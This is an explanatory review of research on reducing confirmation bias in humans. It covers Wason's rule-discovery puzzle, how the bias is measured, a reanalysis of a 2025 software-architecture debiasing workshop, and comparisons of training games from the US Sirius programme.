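# Reducing confirmation bias: what debiasing studies show and which countermeasures have been proposed

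## What confirmation bias is and how debiasing is tested

Confirmation bias is the tendency to search for, interpret and weigh evidence in ways that favour a belief one already holds. For example, a doctor who suspects pneumonia may ask about coughing and fever but not about symptoms that would point to a blood clot. Francis Bacon described the tendency in 1620, and psychologists have studied it in the laboratory since about 1960. Debiasing is any attempt to reduce a systematic error of judgement by changing the person or the procedure. Several research teams and reviewers report that debiasing reduces confirmation bias less than it reduces other biases. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what they measured, because psychologists have used the term "confirmation bias" for several different behaviours.

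*Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) describes the bias as building a one-sided case without noticing, unlike a lawyer, who does it on purpose. People sometimes have a motive, such as defending a belief they would hate to lose, but they also treat evidence one-sidedly on questions in which they have no stake. Nickerson argued that any adequate explanation has to cover both cases.

Confirmation bias can enter at different points. In biased search, people look mainly for evidence that would support their view. In biased interpretation, they judge evidence more favorably when it agrees with them. The psychologist Deanna Kuhn, whose work Nickerson reviewed, found that children and young adults interpreted identical evidence differently depending on whether it bore on a theory they liked or one they did not. Her participants also showed biased recall, remembering the evidence as fitting their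 theories better than it had. People may also stick with a decision after meeting evidence against it. Some psychologists use "confirmation bias" only for biased search, and others use it for all of these. Researchers who want to count instances of it, like those who observed software architects at work, must therefore choose a definition first.

### Wason's number puzzle

Much of the laboratory work builds on a puzzle from Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule he had in mind. To discover it, they wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and he told them whether each set followed the rule. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

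Here is the complete run of one student, a 19-year-old in her first year.

| Numbers tried | Her reason | Obeys the rule? | Rule she then announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | two added each time | yes | |
| 14, 16, 18 | even numbers in order | yes | |
| 20, 22, 24 | same reason | yes | |
| 1, 3, 5 | two added each time | yes | Start anywhere and keep adding two (wrong) |
| 2, 6, 10 | middle number is the average of the others | yes | |
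| 1, 50, 99 | same reason | yes | The middle number is the average of the others (wrong) |
| 3, 10, 17 | seven added each time | yes | |
| 0, 3, 6 | three added each time | yes | Neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount (wrong) |
| 12, 8, 4 | same number subtracted each time | no | Keep adding the same number (wrong) |
| 1, 4, 9 | any numbers in order of size | yes | Any three numbers in order of size (right) |

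It took her 17 minutes. The sets in the first four rows all go up in twos. Any such set is also in increasing order, so each of these tests was bound to get a "yes" whether her rule or Wason's was right.

Nickerson expresses this as a likelihood ratio, the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if a rival is true. For 8, 10, 12, the probability of a "yes" is 1 under both "add two" and "increasing order", so the ratio is 1 and the answer gives no reason to prefer either rule. For 1, 4, 9, the probability of a "yes" is 0 under "add two" and 1 under "increasing order", so a single "yes" refutes "add two". She could have tried 1, 4, 9 on her first turn. A "no" to 6, 4, 2 would not have helped her, because both rules forbid that set. Between these two rules, only a "yes" to a set that "add two" forbids can refute "add two".

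She tested her hypotheses on cases where they predicted a "yes", which psychologists call a positive test strategy. They disagree about whether this is a mistake outside Wason's puzzle. Her run also includes one refutation, because the "yes" to 1, 3, 5 ruled out the idea about even numbers she had mentioned two rows earlier. N. E. Wetherick objected in 1962 that an onlooker cannot tell from the numbers alone whether someone is trying to confirm one idea or eliminate another, which is still a problem for anyone scoring these runs.

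Six of Wason's 29 students announced the right rule on their first attempt. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced any. Those who were right the first time had tried 8 sets on average before announcing a rule, against fewer than 4 for those whose first announcement was wrong. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason’s rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) reports a similar result from later experiments, with about 20% of people finding the rule on the first attempt.

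Some students also refused to revise their rules. After being told that a rule was wrong, they next tried a set of numbers that still fitted it in more than half the cases. Three students announced the same rule again in different words. One such rule was first described as a number, its double and its triple, and then as three numbers in which the middle one is double the first and two-thirds of the third. Wason compared this to magical thinking, in which people blame a spell's failure on someone mispronouncing it.

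### Cards, interviews and contested topics

Wason's other famous puzzle uses four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, showing, say, E, C, 4 and 9. People are asked to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most turn over E and 4, but only E and 9 could reveal a violation, since nothing behind the 4 can break the rule.

The interview task tests how people choose questions to ask a stranger. The behavioural scientist Carey Morewedge, who develops debiasing training, describes the original 1978 study in The Journalist's Resource's *Confirmation bias in journalism*. Mark Snyder and William Swann asked 58 students to choose 12 questions from a list of 26. Some had to find out whether a stranger was an extravert, and the others whether the stranger was an introvert. Students checking for extraversion were 52% more likely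 than the others to choose questions that presumed extraversion, and students checking for introversion were 115% more likely to choose questions that presumed introversion. But the list consisted largely of loaded questions, and when later experimenters offered more neutral ones, people mostly picked questions that could tell the two types apart.

Researchers use selective-exposure tests to study beliefs that people care about, which none of the previous tests involve. They ask people where they stand on an issue such as gun control, show them the titles of articles for and against, and let them choose what to read. The score is the number of chosen articles that support a person's view minus the number that oppose it.

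In a biased-assimilation test, everyone reads the same material instead of choosing what to read. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one concluding that executions deter murder and the other that they do not. They swapped the conclusions for half the readers, so that each research method appeared with both conclusions. Readers on both sides rated the study that agreed with them as the better research.

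### Do the measures agree?

If all these tests measured one underlying weakness, people who did badly on one would tend to do badly on the rest. Teovanović and Berthet tested this in *On a generality of confirmation bias*, with 200 people in an online session. They wrote three versions each of the cards, the 2-4-6 puzzle and the interview, making nine tasks. In the search version, people chose what information to look for; in the weighing version, they judged whether a piece of evidence was informative; in the recall version, they picked out results they had seen before. A person's bias score on each task was the share of confirming items they chose minus the share of disconfirming items.

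On average people chose 69% of the confirming items and 48% of the disconfirming ones. The bias was largest in search, with an effect size of 1.18 (the average gap divided by how much that gap varied from person to person), compared with 0.59 in recall and 0.31 in weighing. All of the nine tasks showed the bias except the weighing and recall versions of the interview.

Across the 36 pairs of tasks, the average correlation was .22, on a scale where 0 means that one score does not predict another and 1 means that it predicts it perfectly. At .22, one score accounts for about 5% of the variation in another. Noise is part of the reason the average is so low, since about half of the variation in the interview's recall score was random. But noise cannot explain the low correlations among the card scores, which were the steadiest. People who searched the cards one-sidedly were hardly more likely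 than others to remember them one-sidedly (.12), and only a little more likely to weigh them one-sidedly (.23). Bias in weighing the card evidence, however, was closely related to bias in weighing the 2-4-6 evidence (.66). So the scores seem to cluster more by whether people are searching, weighing or recalling than by which puzzle they are working on.

Teovanović and Berthet compared statistical models and reached that conclusion too. A model with a separate tendency for each mental process fitted the scores better than a model with one general tendency, and adding a general tendency to the better model did not improve it. However, participants did all the search tasks, then all the weighing tasks, then all the recall tasks, and the tasks in each block had a similar answer format, so habits of answering may account for part of the clustering. The study also did not include a political or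 moral topic, where people have views to defend.

Other biases are also hard to measure reliably. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases*, gave 1,279 people questionnaires that covered many biases with a few items each, and found that the items correlated poorly with one another. Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, reviewed the field and found reliable measures for a dozen biases but none for confirmation bias, so he built one.

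Two researchers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same debiasing training without contradicting each other. One could teach people to try 1, 4, 9 early, find that their puzzle scores rise sharply, and truthfully report a reduction in confirmation bias. The same people might still dismiss studies that contradict their politics, so a second researcher who measured only how they read studies would report that the training had failed.

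### Levels of treatment

Researchers usually sort debiasing treatments into four strategies distinguished by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. *Debiasing Through Observational Learning* lists them in order: warn people that they may be biased, describe the direction of the bias, give feedback on their judgements, and train them with extensive coaching. In *Debiasing*, Fischhoff (1982) compared debiasing research to destructive testing, in which engineers load a design until it breaks to learn where they can trust it. Trying to eliminate a bias helps researchers learn what sustains it, and succeeding improves people's judgement.

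Warning the student in the table would mean telling her that many people get this puzzle wrong. Describing the direction of the bias would add that they try too many sets that fit their own guess. For feedback, Wason might have gone through her first four sets and pointed out that none of them could have exposed her mistake. Training would mean doing this over a long series of puzzles, with a coach. The effort rises steeply from warning to training, so it matters a lot to an employer or a medical school whether the easier methods work.

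Fischhoff's chapter mainly reviewed work on hindsight bias (the feeling, after an event, that one knew it all along) and overconfidence, and his scheme was later applied to confirmation bias. All four strategies try to change the person. Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016) build on another of Fischhoff's distinctions, between faults in the person and faults in the task. A task can be changed without teaching anybody anything, for example by not telling the laboratory that examines the fingerprints what the detective's theory is.

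### How to tell whether a treatment worked

Suppose a company gives 50 employees a test of confirmation bias, scored from 0 to 20, with higher scores meaning more bias. They average 12. After a training course, they take a similar test and average 9. The standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical score lies from the average, is 4 points. The effect size, written *d* or *g*, is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which here is 3/4, or 0.75. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so the course looks like a success.

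This is a before-and-after design, which can overstate a course's effect. People often do better the second time they take a test because they have seen one like it, and they may also have worked out what the trainers want. Suppose the company had also tested 50 employees who took no course, and that they went from 12 to 10. The fair comparison is then between 9 and 10, so the course improved scores by 1 point and the effect size is 0.25, a third of what it seemed.

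Even that one-point difference might be due to chance, since any two groups of 50 will differ somewhat. Researchers call a difference statistically significant if chance would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time when the treatment has no effect. With 50 people in each group, a gap of 1 point or more would arise by chance about one time in five, so it is not significant. With 400 in each group, it would arise less than one time in a thousand. The effect size is the same in both cases. A significant effect can therefore be too small to matter, and a small study can miss an effect that is large enough to matter.

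Effect sizes from different studies should also be compared with care, because researchers do not all divide by the same measure of spread. Teovanović and Berthet reported an overall effect of 0.89, which is the gap between confirming and disconfirming choices divided by how much that gap varied between people. Dividing by the spread of the raw percentages instead would give about 1.5.

In 2015, Morewedge and his collaborators tested 278 people in Pittsburgh before training, immediately afterwards and again two months later. A third of them watched a half-hour video and the rest played a 90-minute detective game. The team could therefore see whether gains lasted and whether the game worked better than the video. But because everyone received training, the study couldn't separate the effect of training from the effect of practice at the tests.

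Sellier et al. (2019) tested a game that combined a warning, an explanation of the bias's direction, feedback and coaching. They hid their measure of bias in a business case that students encountered in an ordinary course, and compared students who had already played the game with students who had not yet played it.

Branchini and colleagues randomly assigned 180 people to three groups of 60 before giving them the 2-4-6 puzzle. One group learned to list the properties of the starting numbers, name the opposite of each property, and use the opposites to make new sets of numbers. Another learned only to list the properties, and the third got no help. Random assignment prevents more motivated or able people from choosing the training and making it look more effective than it is. Within three attempts, 47 of the 60 people taught to use opposites found the rule, compared with 22 of the 60 who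 got no help.

Of those who only listed properties, 23 succeeded. Without that middle group, the study could not have addressed the objection that any exercise that made people look harder at the numbers would have worked as well. However, the method suits this puzzle unusually well, because the hidden rule is about order and the opposite of "going up" leads straight to a set like 6, 4, 2. A single puzzle taken right after the lesson cannot show whether the method would carry over to other tasks or settings, which psychologists call transfer.

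## The software-architecture experiment that singled out confirmation bias

A software architect decides what the main parts of a system will be and how they connect, such as which database it uses or whether it runs as one large program or many small ones. These choices are expensive to reverse. Borowa, Rebouças de Almeida and Wiese (2025) gave students and working software developers a one-hour workshop on three biases. Their paper, *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making*, reports that anchoring (giving too much weight to the first number, idea or solution one encounters) and optimism bias (overestimating the chance that things will turn out well) fell significantly. Confirmation bias did not, and they urged other researchers to find ways of countering it.

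This is only weak evidence that confirmation bias is especially hard to reduce. The team's published counts for every participant show that confirmation bias fell proportionally almost as much as anchoring, and the study was too small to show whether the workshop affected the two differently.

### Three earlier studies

Klara Borowa, of Warsaw University of Technology, had already studied the problem for several years. For *The Influence of Cognitive Biases on Architectural Technical Debt*, Borowa, Zalewski and Kijas (2021) interviewed 12 practitioners, most of them architects, about technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts and poor design choices cause later. They did not tell the interviewees that they were interested in biases. In the transcripts and notes they counted 155 instances of 12 biases, and the three most common were anchoring (24), optimism bias (20) and confirmation bias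 (19). The later experiments concentrated on those three. One interviewee described a colleague who had written an enormous set of scripts for releasing changes to a live system. He had used a language he was comfortable with and consulted nobody, and other people could hardly understand the result.

The first attempt at a treatment, in Borowa, Dwornik and Zalewski's *Is knowledge the key?* (2021), was a presentation. They recorded two teams of five master's students planning a software project. One team first heard an explanation of the three biases, with examples of how each might affect their project, and the other heard nothing about biases. The team that heard the presentation made a larger share of biased arguments than the other. With only one team in each group, the teams may simply have been different to begin with.

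The recordings were more useful for showing how bias got into the discussions. A student would propose the first idea that came to mind, and if it didn't conflict with the team's earlier decisions, the others rarely objected. If it meant changing one of those decisions, they tended to object for poor reasons, which the researchers attributed to confirmation bias. The researchers proposed three habits: anyone suggesting a solution would name a drawback, the team would list the drawbacks of its decisions at the end of a meeting, and one member would listen for biased objections and point them out.

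In 2022 Borowa's team tested a workshop along these lines on 44 master's students in 12 teams. Each team produced one design before the workshop and another afterwards, and reasoning improved in 10 of the 12. The students made more unbiased statements, but no fewer biased ones. They also rarely managed the listening job, the technique aimed at confirmation bias. Practice or an easier second task might explain the improvement, because the two designs were for different tasks and there were no untrained teams for comparison.

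### What the participants did in 2025

For the new experiment, the researchers recruited 16 students in Warsaw and 20 practitioners in Brazil, Germany and Poland, and grouped them into 18 pairs. The members of each pair had worked on the same system, which the students had built for a university course and the practitioners had worked on in their jobs. The researchers changed the procedure after a trial run with the first two pairs, so the results come from the other 16, eight of students and eight of practitioners.

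Each pair first spent up to half an hour describing its system to a researcher and drawing it as boxes and arrows. The researchers then randomly assigned one member to the workshop while the other took a break. Both then had a meal-length break, so that the trained member would not be more tired than the other during the last task. Finally, each spent up to half an hour alone with the researcher, looking for faults in the system and proposing improvements. In the trial run, partners had done this task together, and one participant held back because the other was a superior. Participants had to think aloud, because people who have time to write an answer can tidy up their reasoning first.

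The workshop started with a short lecture on biases and how they affect architects. Participants then worked on a fictional design problem, and the researcher helped when they struggled. The workshop included personal feedback, which puts it at the third of Fischhoff's four levels, between describing a bias and extensive coaching. It taught three techniques.

- List several possible solutions before settling on one. This was meant to counter both anchoring and confirmation bias, and it replaced the listening job from 2022.
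- Name at least one drawback of each solution, to counter anchoring. A drawback is certain, such as the price of a licence.
- Name at least one risk of each solution, to counter optimism bias. A risk may never come about, such as a server receiving more requests than it can handle.

The researcher who ran each session transcribed the recording, translated it into English and cut it into segments, one for each design decision. This researcher also deleted any mention of the workshop and shuffled the segments. A second researcher labelled the biased statements without knowing who had made them, and a third checked the labels. This was much more careful than the earlier studies, but a coder could probably still guess sometimes who had attended the workshop, for example when someone listed three options and named a drawback and a risk for each.

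### What counted as confirmation bias

The team's coding guide, *Debiasing architectural decision-making*, defines confirmation bias as an "unfounded reluctance to change the design" when a change would probably help. A developer at a marketing company, for example, said he would not split up part of the system because "that's what [colleague] and I have defined as the actual system." Of the behaviours that psychologists call confirmation bias, this is closest to sticking with a decision after meeting evidence against it. Unlike people in most laboratory tests of confirmation bias, the participants did not search for information or weigh evidence, so one can infer little from whether this score falls about how they would search for evidence.

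The label also depends on the coder's opinion of the design, because the coder has to judge that the change would have been an improvement and that the speaker had no good reason to resist it. In one typical case from the guide, a participant admits a problem and then explains why the team built the system that way, without suggesting anything better. That explanation could be an excuse, but the participant could also be remembering a constraint that the coder doesn't know about.

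Confirmation bias also overlaps with anchoring. Coders were to mark a statement as anchoring if the speaker chose a new solution, or kept the existing one, without giving any facts, so a bare refusal to change the design could plausibly be coded as either bias. Across the two categories combined, the untrained participants made 118 statements and the trained ones made 83, a fall of 30%.

The scoring rules also make a fall in measured anchoring more likely. Under the guide, a speaker who mentions more than one new solution is not counted as anchored, even if they say nothing factual about any of them. One participant was not counted as anchored after wondering about replacing some sensors with "a smartwatch, a mobile phone". The workshop taught participants to list several solutions, so anyone who did so would automatically avoid some anchoring labels. The guide has no such exemption for confirmation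 bias, which may explain part of the difference between the two results.

### The results

The table shows the average number of biased statements per person. The counts of pairs, the percentages and the two-sided p-values come from reworking the figures Borowa and colleagues published.

| | Untrained | Trained | Fall | Pairs in which the trained person made fewer / more / the same | p, one-sided | p, two-sided |
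|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 4.13 | 2.75 | 33% | 9 / 3 / 4 | 0.041 | 0.083 |
| Optimism bias | 3.13 | 1.13 | 64% | 9 / 3 / 4 | 0.040 | 0.081 |
| Confirmation bias | 3.25 | 2.44 | 25% | 7 / 3 / 6 | 0.206 | 0.41 |

(The paper prints 2.24 as the trained group's average for confirmation bias. That appears to be a slip, since the individual counts add up to 39 statements among 16 people, which is 2.44. The paper's own average for all three biases together, 6.31, also comes out right only with 2.44.)

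The researchers used one-sided tests, which look only for a fall. This is defensible because they predicted a fall in advance. But training can also backfire, and a two-sided test allows for both possibilities. Two-sided tests double the p-values, and then none of the three falls has a p-value below 0.05, the threshold for significance.

Even so, the workshop seems to have helped. The fall in the three biases combined, from 10.50 statements to 6.31, remains significant on a two-sided test (p = 0.022), as does the fall in the share of biased arguments, from about 50% to 23%. The trained person had the lower share in 14 of the 16 pairs. Trained participants also gave nearly twice as many unbiased arguments for solutions (11.4 against 6.1).

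It is harder to say whether the workshop's content caused the improvement. The other half of each pair had a break, so an hour spent on any design exercise with an attentive researcher might have helped as much. Borowa and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that future studies give the comparison group a placebo session. They also did not retest anyone later, so the improvement may have worn off within weeks.

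The increases in the use of the techniques did not closely match the reductions in the biases they were meant to counter. Trained people listed several solutions more than twice as often as their partners (3.81 times against 1.75), the largest increase of the three, yet confirmation bias fell the least. They named risks only somewhat more often (3.25 against 2.13, not a significant rise), yet optimism bias, the target of that technique, fell the most. If the techniques had caused the reductions, one would expect something closer to the reverse. Perhaps the lecture mattered more than the techniques, or perhaps the counts are too noisy to show the pattern.

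### Why the different p-values don't show a difference

The p-values of 0.041 for anchoring and 0.206 for confirmation bias do not by themselves show that the workshop worked against the first and failed against the second. Statisticians have long warned against this inference. *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant* (Gelman and Stern, 2006) shows that even p-values that lie far apart can come from results that are not reliably different, a problem separate from the arbitrariness of the 0.05 limit.

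In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052*, Gelman (2019) gives the extreme example of two hypothetical, identical experiments, one with a p-value of 0.2, which almost everyone would dismiss, and the other with 0.005, which most researchers would call strong evidence. The first estimate is 1.28 standard errors from zero and the second is 2.81, so they are 1.53 apart. A standard error is roughly how far chance typically pushes an estimate from the truth. Because both estimates are uncertain, the standard error of the gap between them is about 1.41 (the square root of 2) times that of either estimate. The gap is therefore about 1.1 of its own standard errors (1.53 divided by 1.41), and chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a quarter of the time.

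In the architecture experiment, anchoring fell by 1.38 statements per person and confirmation bias by 0.81, a gap of a little over half a statement. That gap itself needs to be tested. Because the same people produced both numbers, one can calculate for each pair how much more anchoring fell than confirmation bias did, and test whether those differences tend in one direction. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, the kind the researchers used, suits this. It ranks the nonzero differences by size and compares the ranks of the positive ones with those of the negative ones. It gives a two-sided p of about 0.31 for anchoring against confirmation bias, and about 0.24 for optimism bias against confirmation bias, where the gap looks much wider.

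So the experiment offers no good evidence that the workshop was less effective against confirmation bias than against the other two biases. It also does not show that the three responded equally, because with 16 pairs it could easily have missed a real difference of moderate size.

### Two unusual pairs

The result for confirmation bias depends heavily on two pairs of practitioners. The researchers call them P7 and P4.

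In P7, a pair of architects at a large retail company, the untrained architect made 21 statements that the coders labelled as confirmation bias, 40% of the total for all 16 untrained people. The trained architect made 6, while talking more overall. Without this pair, the average is 2.07 for the untrained and 2.20 for the trained, a slight rise instead of a fall.

P4 showed the opposite pattern. Its trained member, the marketing developer who didn't want to split up the system, made 11 such statements, while his partner made 1. Leaving out P4 instead makes the drop about 45%. Leaving out both pairs makes it 27%, close to the original figure.

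The drop in anchoring is steadier, staying between 23% and 49% whichever single pair one removes. This supports the researchers' reading, since at least the drop in anchoring does not depend on one person. The drop in optimism bias depends more on P7, whose untrained architect made 23 of the 50 optimistic statements, but optimism bias would still fall by about half without that pair.

In P4, the trained developer discussed 19 design decisions in his half hour and his partner discussed 9, the widest gap in the study. Borowa and colleagues suspected that he had overloaded himself, so they advise teachers not to let people rush through many decisions. Discussing more decisions gave him more chances to say something biased, but that explains only part of the result. He made more than one reluctant statement for every two decisions, while his partner made one in nine decisions.

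### Where the three remedies came from

The researchers believed that confirmation bias had persisted and suggested routine, earlier bad experiences and overconfidence as possible causes. As remedies for future studies to consider, they proposed interrupting routine, discussing the bad experiences and warning overconfident people. They tested none of these remedies. They also did not measure participants' routines, past failures or confidence, so the causes are guesses too, although some have more support than others.

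Practitioners seemed more biased than students, with untrained practitioners averaging 4.6 statements that showed confirmation bias and untrained students 1.9. The researchers thought routine might play a part, citing work by Gul Calikli and Ayse Bener that found more confirmation bias in active software testers than in former testers. They suggested that architects too might benefit from spending some time on other work. But most of the gap comes from the retail architect, who made 21 such statements. Without that architect, the practitioners' average is 2.3, not far above the students'. Practitioners also made almost twice as many arguments in favour of solutions as students did, so the coders had more to label.

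The researchers' second explanation for the same gap was attachment. A practitioner may spend years polishing a system that the company has to sell, while a student can more easily criticise a finished course project. Attachment seems at least as likely an explanation as routine, and it isn't obvious that an afternoon of different work would make people less attached to what they have built. The earlier interviews give routine some support, as Borowa and colleagues had listed habit among the things that came before confirmation bias in the architects' stories, but they had also listed it for several other biases.

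The evidence about bad experiences is weaker. Trained practitioners made slightly more biased objections to solutions than untrained ones, 20 compared with 17, and the researchers wondered whether the trained practitioners were dismissing options that had once failed them. Pair P4 accounts for the whole difference, since the trained developer made 9 such objections and his untrained partner made 1. In the other seven pairs, trained practitioners made fewer than untrained ones, 11 compared with 16.

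But the interviews give a separate reason to care about past failures. One interviewee had tried to keep a register of the technical debt in his or her organisation, but colleagues, including managers, would not report their own because they were ashamed of old mistakes and afraid of the consequences. Borowa and her co-authors linked this kind of fear to confirmation bias and recommended a workplace where people can admit mistakes and expect help. Discussing failures would be one way to build it. The 2025 proposal doesn't specify whether its aim is to build such a workplace or to get architects to ask whether a technology that failed in 2015 would fail again now.

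The evidence for overconfidence comes from two people. One was a student who told the researcher during the workshop that they had already read the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's popular book on biases. This student then made three statements showing confirmation bias, compared with the partner's one, and did worse than the partner on most other measures. The other was the chief technology officer of a finance company, who seemed to find the workshop trivial and afterwards used the techniques less than his partner. Any overconfidence did him no visible harm, since he made only 6 biased statements of any kind to his partner's 21, one of the largest gaps in the study.

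The proposed remedy, a warning for overconfident people, is also odd given the team's own results. Everyone in the workshop had already heard that biases affect people like them, as had the five students in the 2021 presentation, and the student with Kahneman's book had read several hundred pages on the subject. A new warning would have to give overconfident people something the first one left out, perhaps proof of their own mistakes.

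## Training studies that measured several biases side by side

The architecture experiment was too small to show whether confirmation bias responds less to training than anchoring and optimism bias do. Other researchers have trained hundreds of people to reduce several biases at once and measured each bias before and after. Confirmation bias usually fell, sometimes by a lot. When the biases were ranked by how much they fell, it was often in the lower half but seldom last, and the order varied between studies.

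Much of this evidence comes from a US government programme called Sirius. In 2005 a presidential commission concluded that American intelligence analysts had been so sure Iraq possessed weapons of mass destruction that they discounted evidence to the contrary. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, later paid several teams to build computer games that would make analysts less biased. It chose six biases. Besides confirmation bias and anchoring, they were:

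- Fundamental attribution error: explaining what people do by their character when their situation explains it better.
- Bias blind spot: seeing oneself as less biased than other people.
- Representativeness: judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case.
- Projection: assuming that other people think and feel as one does oneself.

The MITRE Corporation and the Educational Testing Service built the programme's standard test. According to their report, *The Assessment of Biases in Cognition* (Gertner, Zaromb and colleagues, 2016), IARPA split the biases between two phases, and the teams worked on confirmation bias, attribution error and the blind spot until September 2013 and on the other three after that. A ranking of all six therefore compares results from different people who played different games.

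### A game against a video

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) compared a detective game with a half-hour video, both produced under Sirius. *Debiasing Decisions* reports two experiments, one for each phase of Sirius. In the first game, *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, the player searches for a missing neighbour and clears her of a crime, making decisions on limited evidence that give plenty of chances to be biased. After each level, experts explain the biases, and players estimate how biased they were before seeing how biased they actually were. They also get practice problems on confirmation bias, with immediate feedback. The video, *Unbiasing Your Biases*, offers definitions, acted scenes and advice, but no practice or feedback.

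The researchers randomly assigned people to the game or the video and scored each bias from 0 to 100, using different but equivalent questions in each test. In the first experiment, 243 people completed the training session and 196 took the follow-up test eight weeks later. The second experiment used a new game and a new video about anchoring, representativeness and projection. It had 238 people, and 192 of them took the follow-up test after 12 weeks.

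The table gives the effect sizes, ordered by what remained of the game's effect at follow-up.

| Bias | Game, straight after | Game, 8 or 12 weeks later | Video, straight after | Video, 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Attribution error | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
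| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Projection | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |

Immediately after the game, confirmation bias had fallen about as much as attribution error and projection, and more than the bias blind spot or anchoring. Weeks later, about half of that improvement had disappeared, so confirmation bias ranked fifth of the six biases for improvement. Only projection lost as much of its improvement. The video initially reduced confirmation bias less than the game did, and its remaining effect of 0.26 after eight weeks is barely distinguishable from no effect in a group of 66 people.

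The exact order of the biases is unreliable, because each of the game's follow-up figures comes from about 130 people and could easily be off by 0.2 in either direction. The bottom four might well change places if someone repeated the study. Comparisons within the first experiment are more reliable, because the same people took all three tests after the same training. In that experiment, confirmation bias came last of the three at eight weeks in both groups.

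Morewedge and colleagues appear to have calculated effect sizes by dividing the average improvement by how much improvement varied from person to person, since some of their published test statistics fit that formula. A modest improvement can therefore produce a large effect size if nearly everyone improved by a similar amount. For representativeness, the video had a larger effect size than the game immediately after training (1.80 against 1.51), but the game's players ended up less biased than the video's viewers once the researchers adjusted for starting scores.

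The researchers also tested whether people could recognise the biases and tell them apart. In the first experiment, scores on this test rose from 35 to 69 out of 100 among people who watched the video, and only from 36 to 59 among those who played the game. But the players were less biased than the viewers in their own judgements, so people can evidently learn what confirmation bias is without getting much better at avoiding it.

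### Tasks the game did not teach

Morewedge and colleagues measured confirmation bias with six kinds of task and taught only three of them in the game. These were the interview task, working out which of several possible causes had produced a result (by changing one thing at a time), and one of Wason's two puzzles. The supplement attaches the wrong date to each puzzle, so it is hard to tell whether players practised the cards or the number sets. The game left out the other Wason puzzle, choosing between a bland option and one with striking strengths and weaknesses, and judging whether two things tend to occur together.

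Immediately after the game, bias had fallen by 0.78 on the taught tasks and 0.79 on the untaught ones. Eight weeks later, the reductions were 0.24 and 0.65. When the researchers adjusted for starting scores, the two sets of tasks no longer differed at eight weeks, which suggests that the reduction was larger on the untaught tasks because people had more bias to lose on them.

Morewedge and colleagues take this as evidence that the training generalised. The result is encouraging because scores on different confirmation-bias tasks correlate only weakly. But all six tasks were short problems on a screen, and the participants knew they were in a study about their judgement.

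Because there was no untrained group, some of the improvement on both kinds of task may have come from practice at the tests. The comparison between the game and the video avoids this problem, because both groups took the same tests. At eight weeks, people who played the game still showed less confirmation bias than those who watched the video, by roughly a third of a standard deviation going by the published statistics. Unless the video increased confirmation bias, the game must have reduced it by at least about that much. The business-case experiment by Sellier et al. had an untrained group, but it measured only confirmation bias, so it cannot help with the ranking.

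### Other games, other orders

Martey, Shaw and colleagues (2014), in *Testing the Power of Game Lessons*, tested a different Sirius game on 480 students at three American universities. Of these, 391 steered a character through rooms of puzzles about confirmation bias, attribution error and bias blind spot, and 89 watched a video on the same subjects. The researchers scored each bias from −100 to +100, with 0 meant to represent no bias.

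Players' average scores fell from 24 to −15 for attribution error, from 24 to 12 for confirmation bias, and from 14 to 11 for the blind spot. The negative attribution score means that players now tended to reject explanations based on character, and Martey and colleagues say they are still working out where the unbiased point on that scale should be. The video cut attribution error by 59%, but confirmation bias barely changed, going from 22 to 23.

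Eight weeks later, 184 students answered the follow-up questionnaire. The players had kept all of their improvement on confirmation bias but lost much of their improvement on attribution error. The video's viewers now showed less confirmation bias too, 17 compared with 23 before training, although they had not improved on the day of training. Practice at the test or chance seems a better explanation than a delayed effect of the video, and practice or chance could also account for some of the players' improvement. The game's advantage over the video on confirmation bias was no longer significant.

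In a more recent study, training reduced confirmation bias more than the blind spot. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, trained analysts who help a European government forecast threats such as floods and terrorism, along with master's students in related subjects. Usable answers came from 56 analysts and 116 students. The training was a 15-minute lecture followed by a group exercise on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. The analysts showed less confirmation bias than the students from the start, even on questions unrelated to their work, but both groups improved by similar amounts. The researchers chose the business case to illustrate confirmation bias in particular, so the training covered the blind spot less. The study had no untrained group and tested people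 only on the day of the training.

The next table compares these three studies on one scale, the average improvement divided by how much improvement varied between people. The figures for the two newly introduced studies are approximate, calculated from their published averages and test statistics.

| Study | Time of test | Confirmation bias | Attribution error | Bias blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
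| Morewedge and colleagues, game | straight after | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| | 8 weeks | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Martey and colleagues, game | straight after | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| | 8 weeks | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Heerma van Voss and colleagues | straight after | 0.3 | not measured | 0.2 |

Results for the bias blind spot varied the most between studies. It barely changed in Martey's game, while in Morewedge's the improvement lasted better than it did for the other two biases. One likely reason is that Morewedge's players had to estimate their own bias and then saw their actual score, which taught them about the blind spot directly. Explaining biases to people may do little to reduce the blind spot, or may even increase it. In MITRE's trials of the standard test, people who knew more about biases tended to have a larger blind spot.

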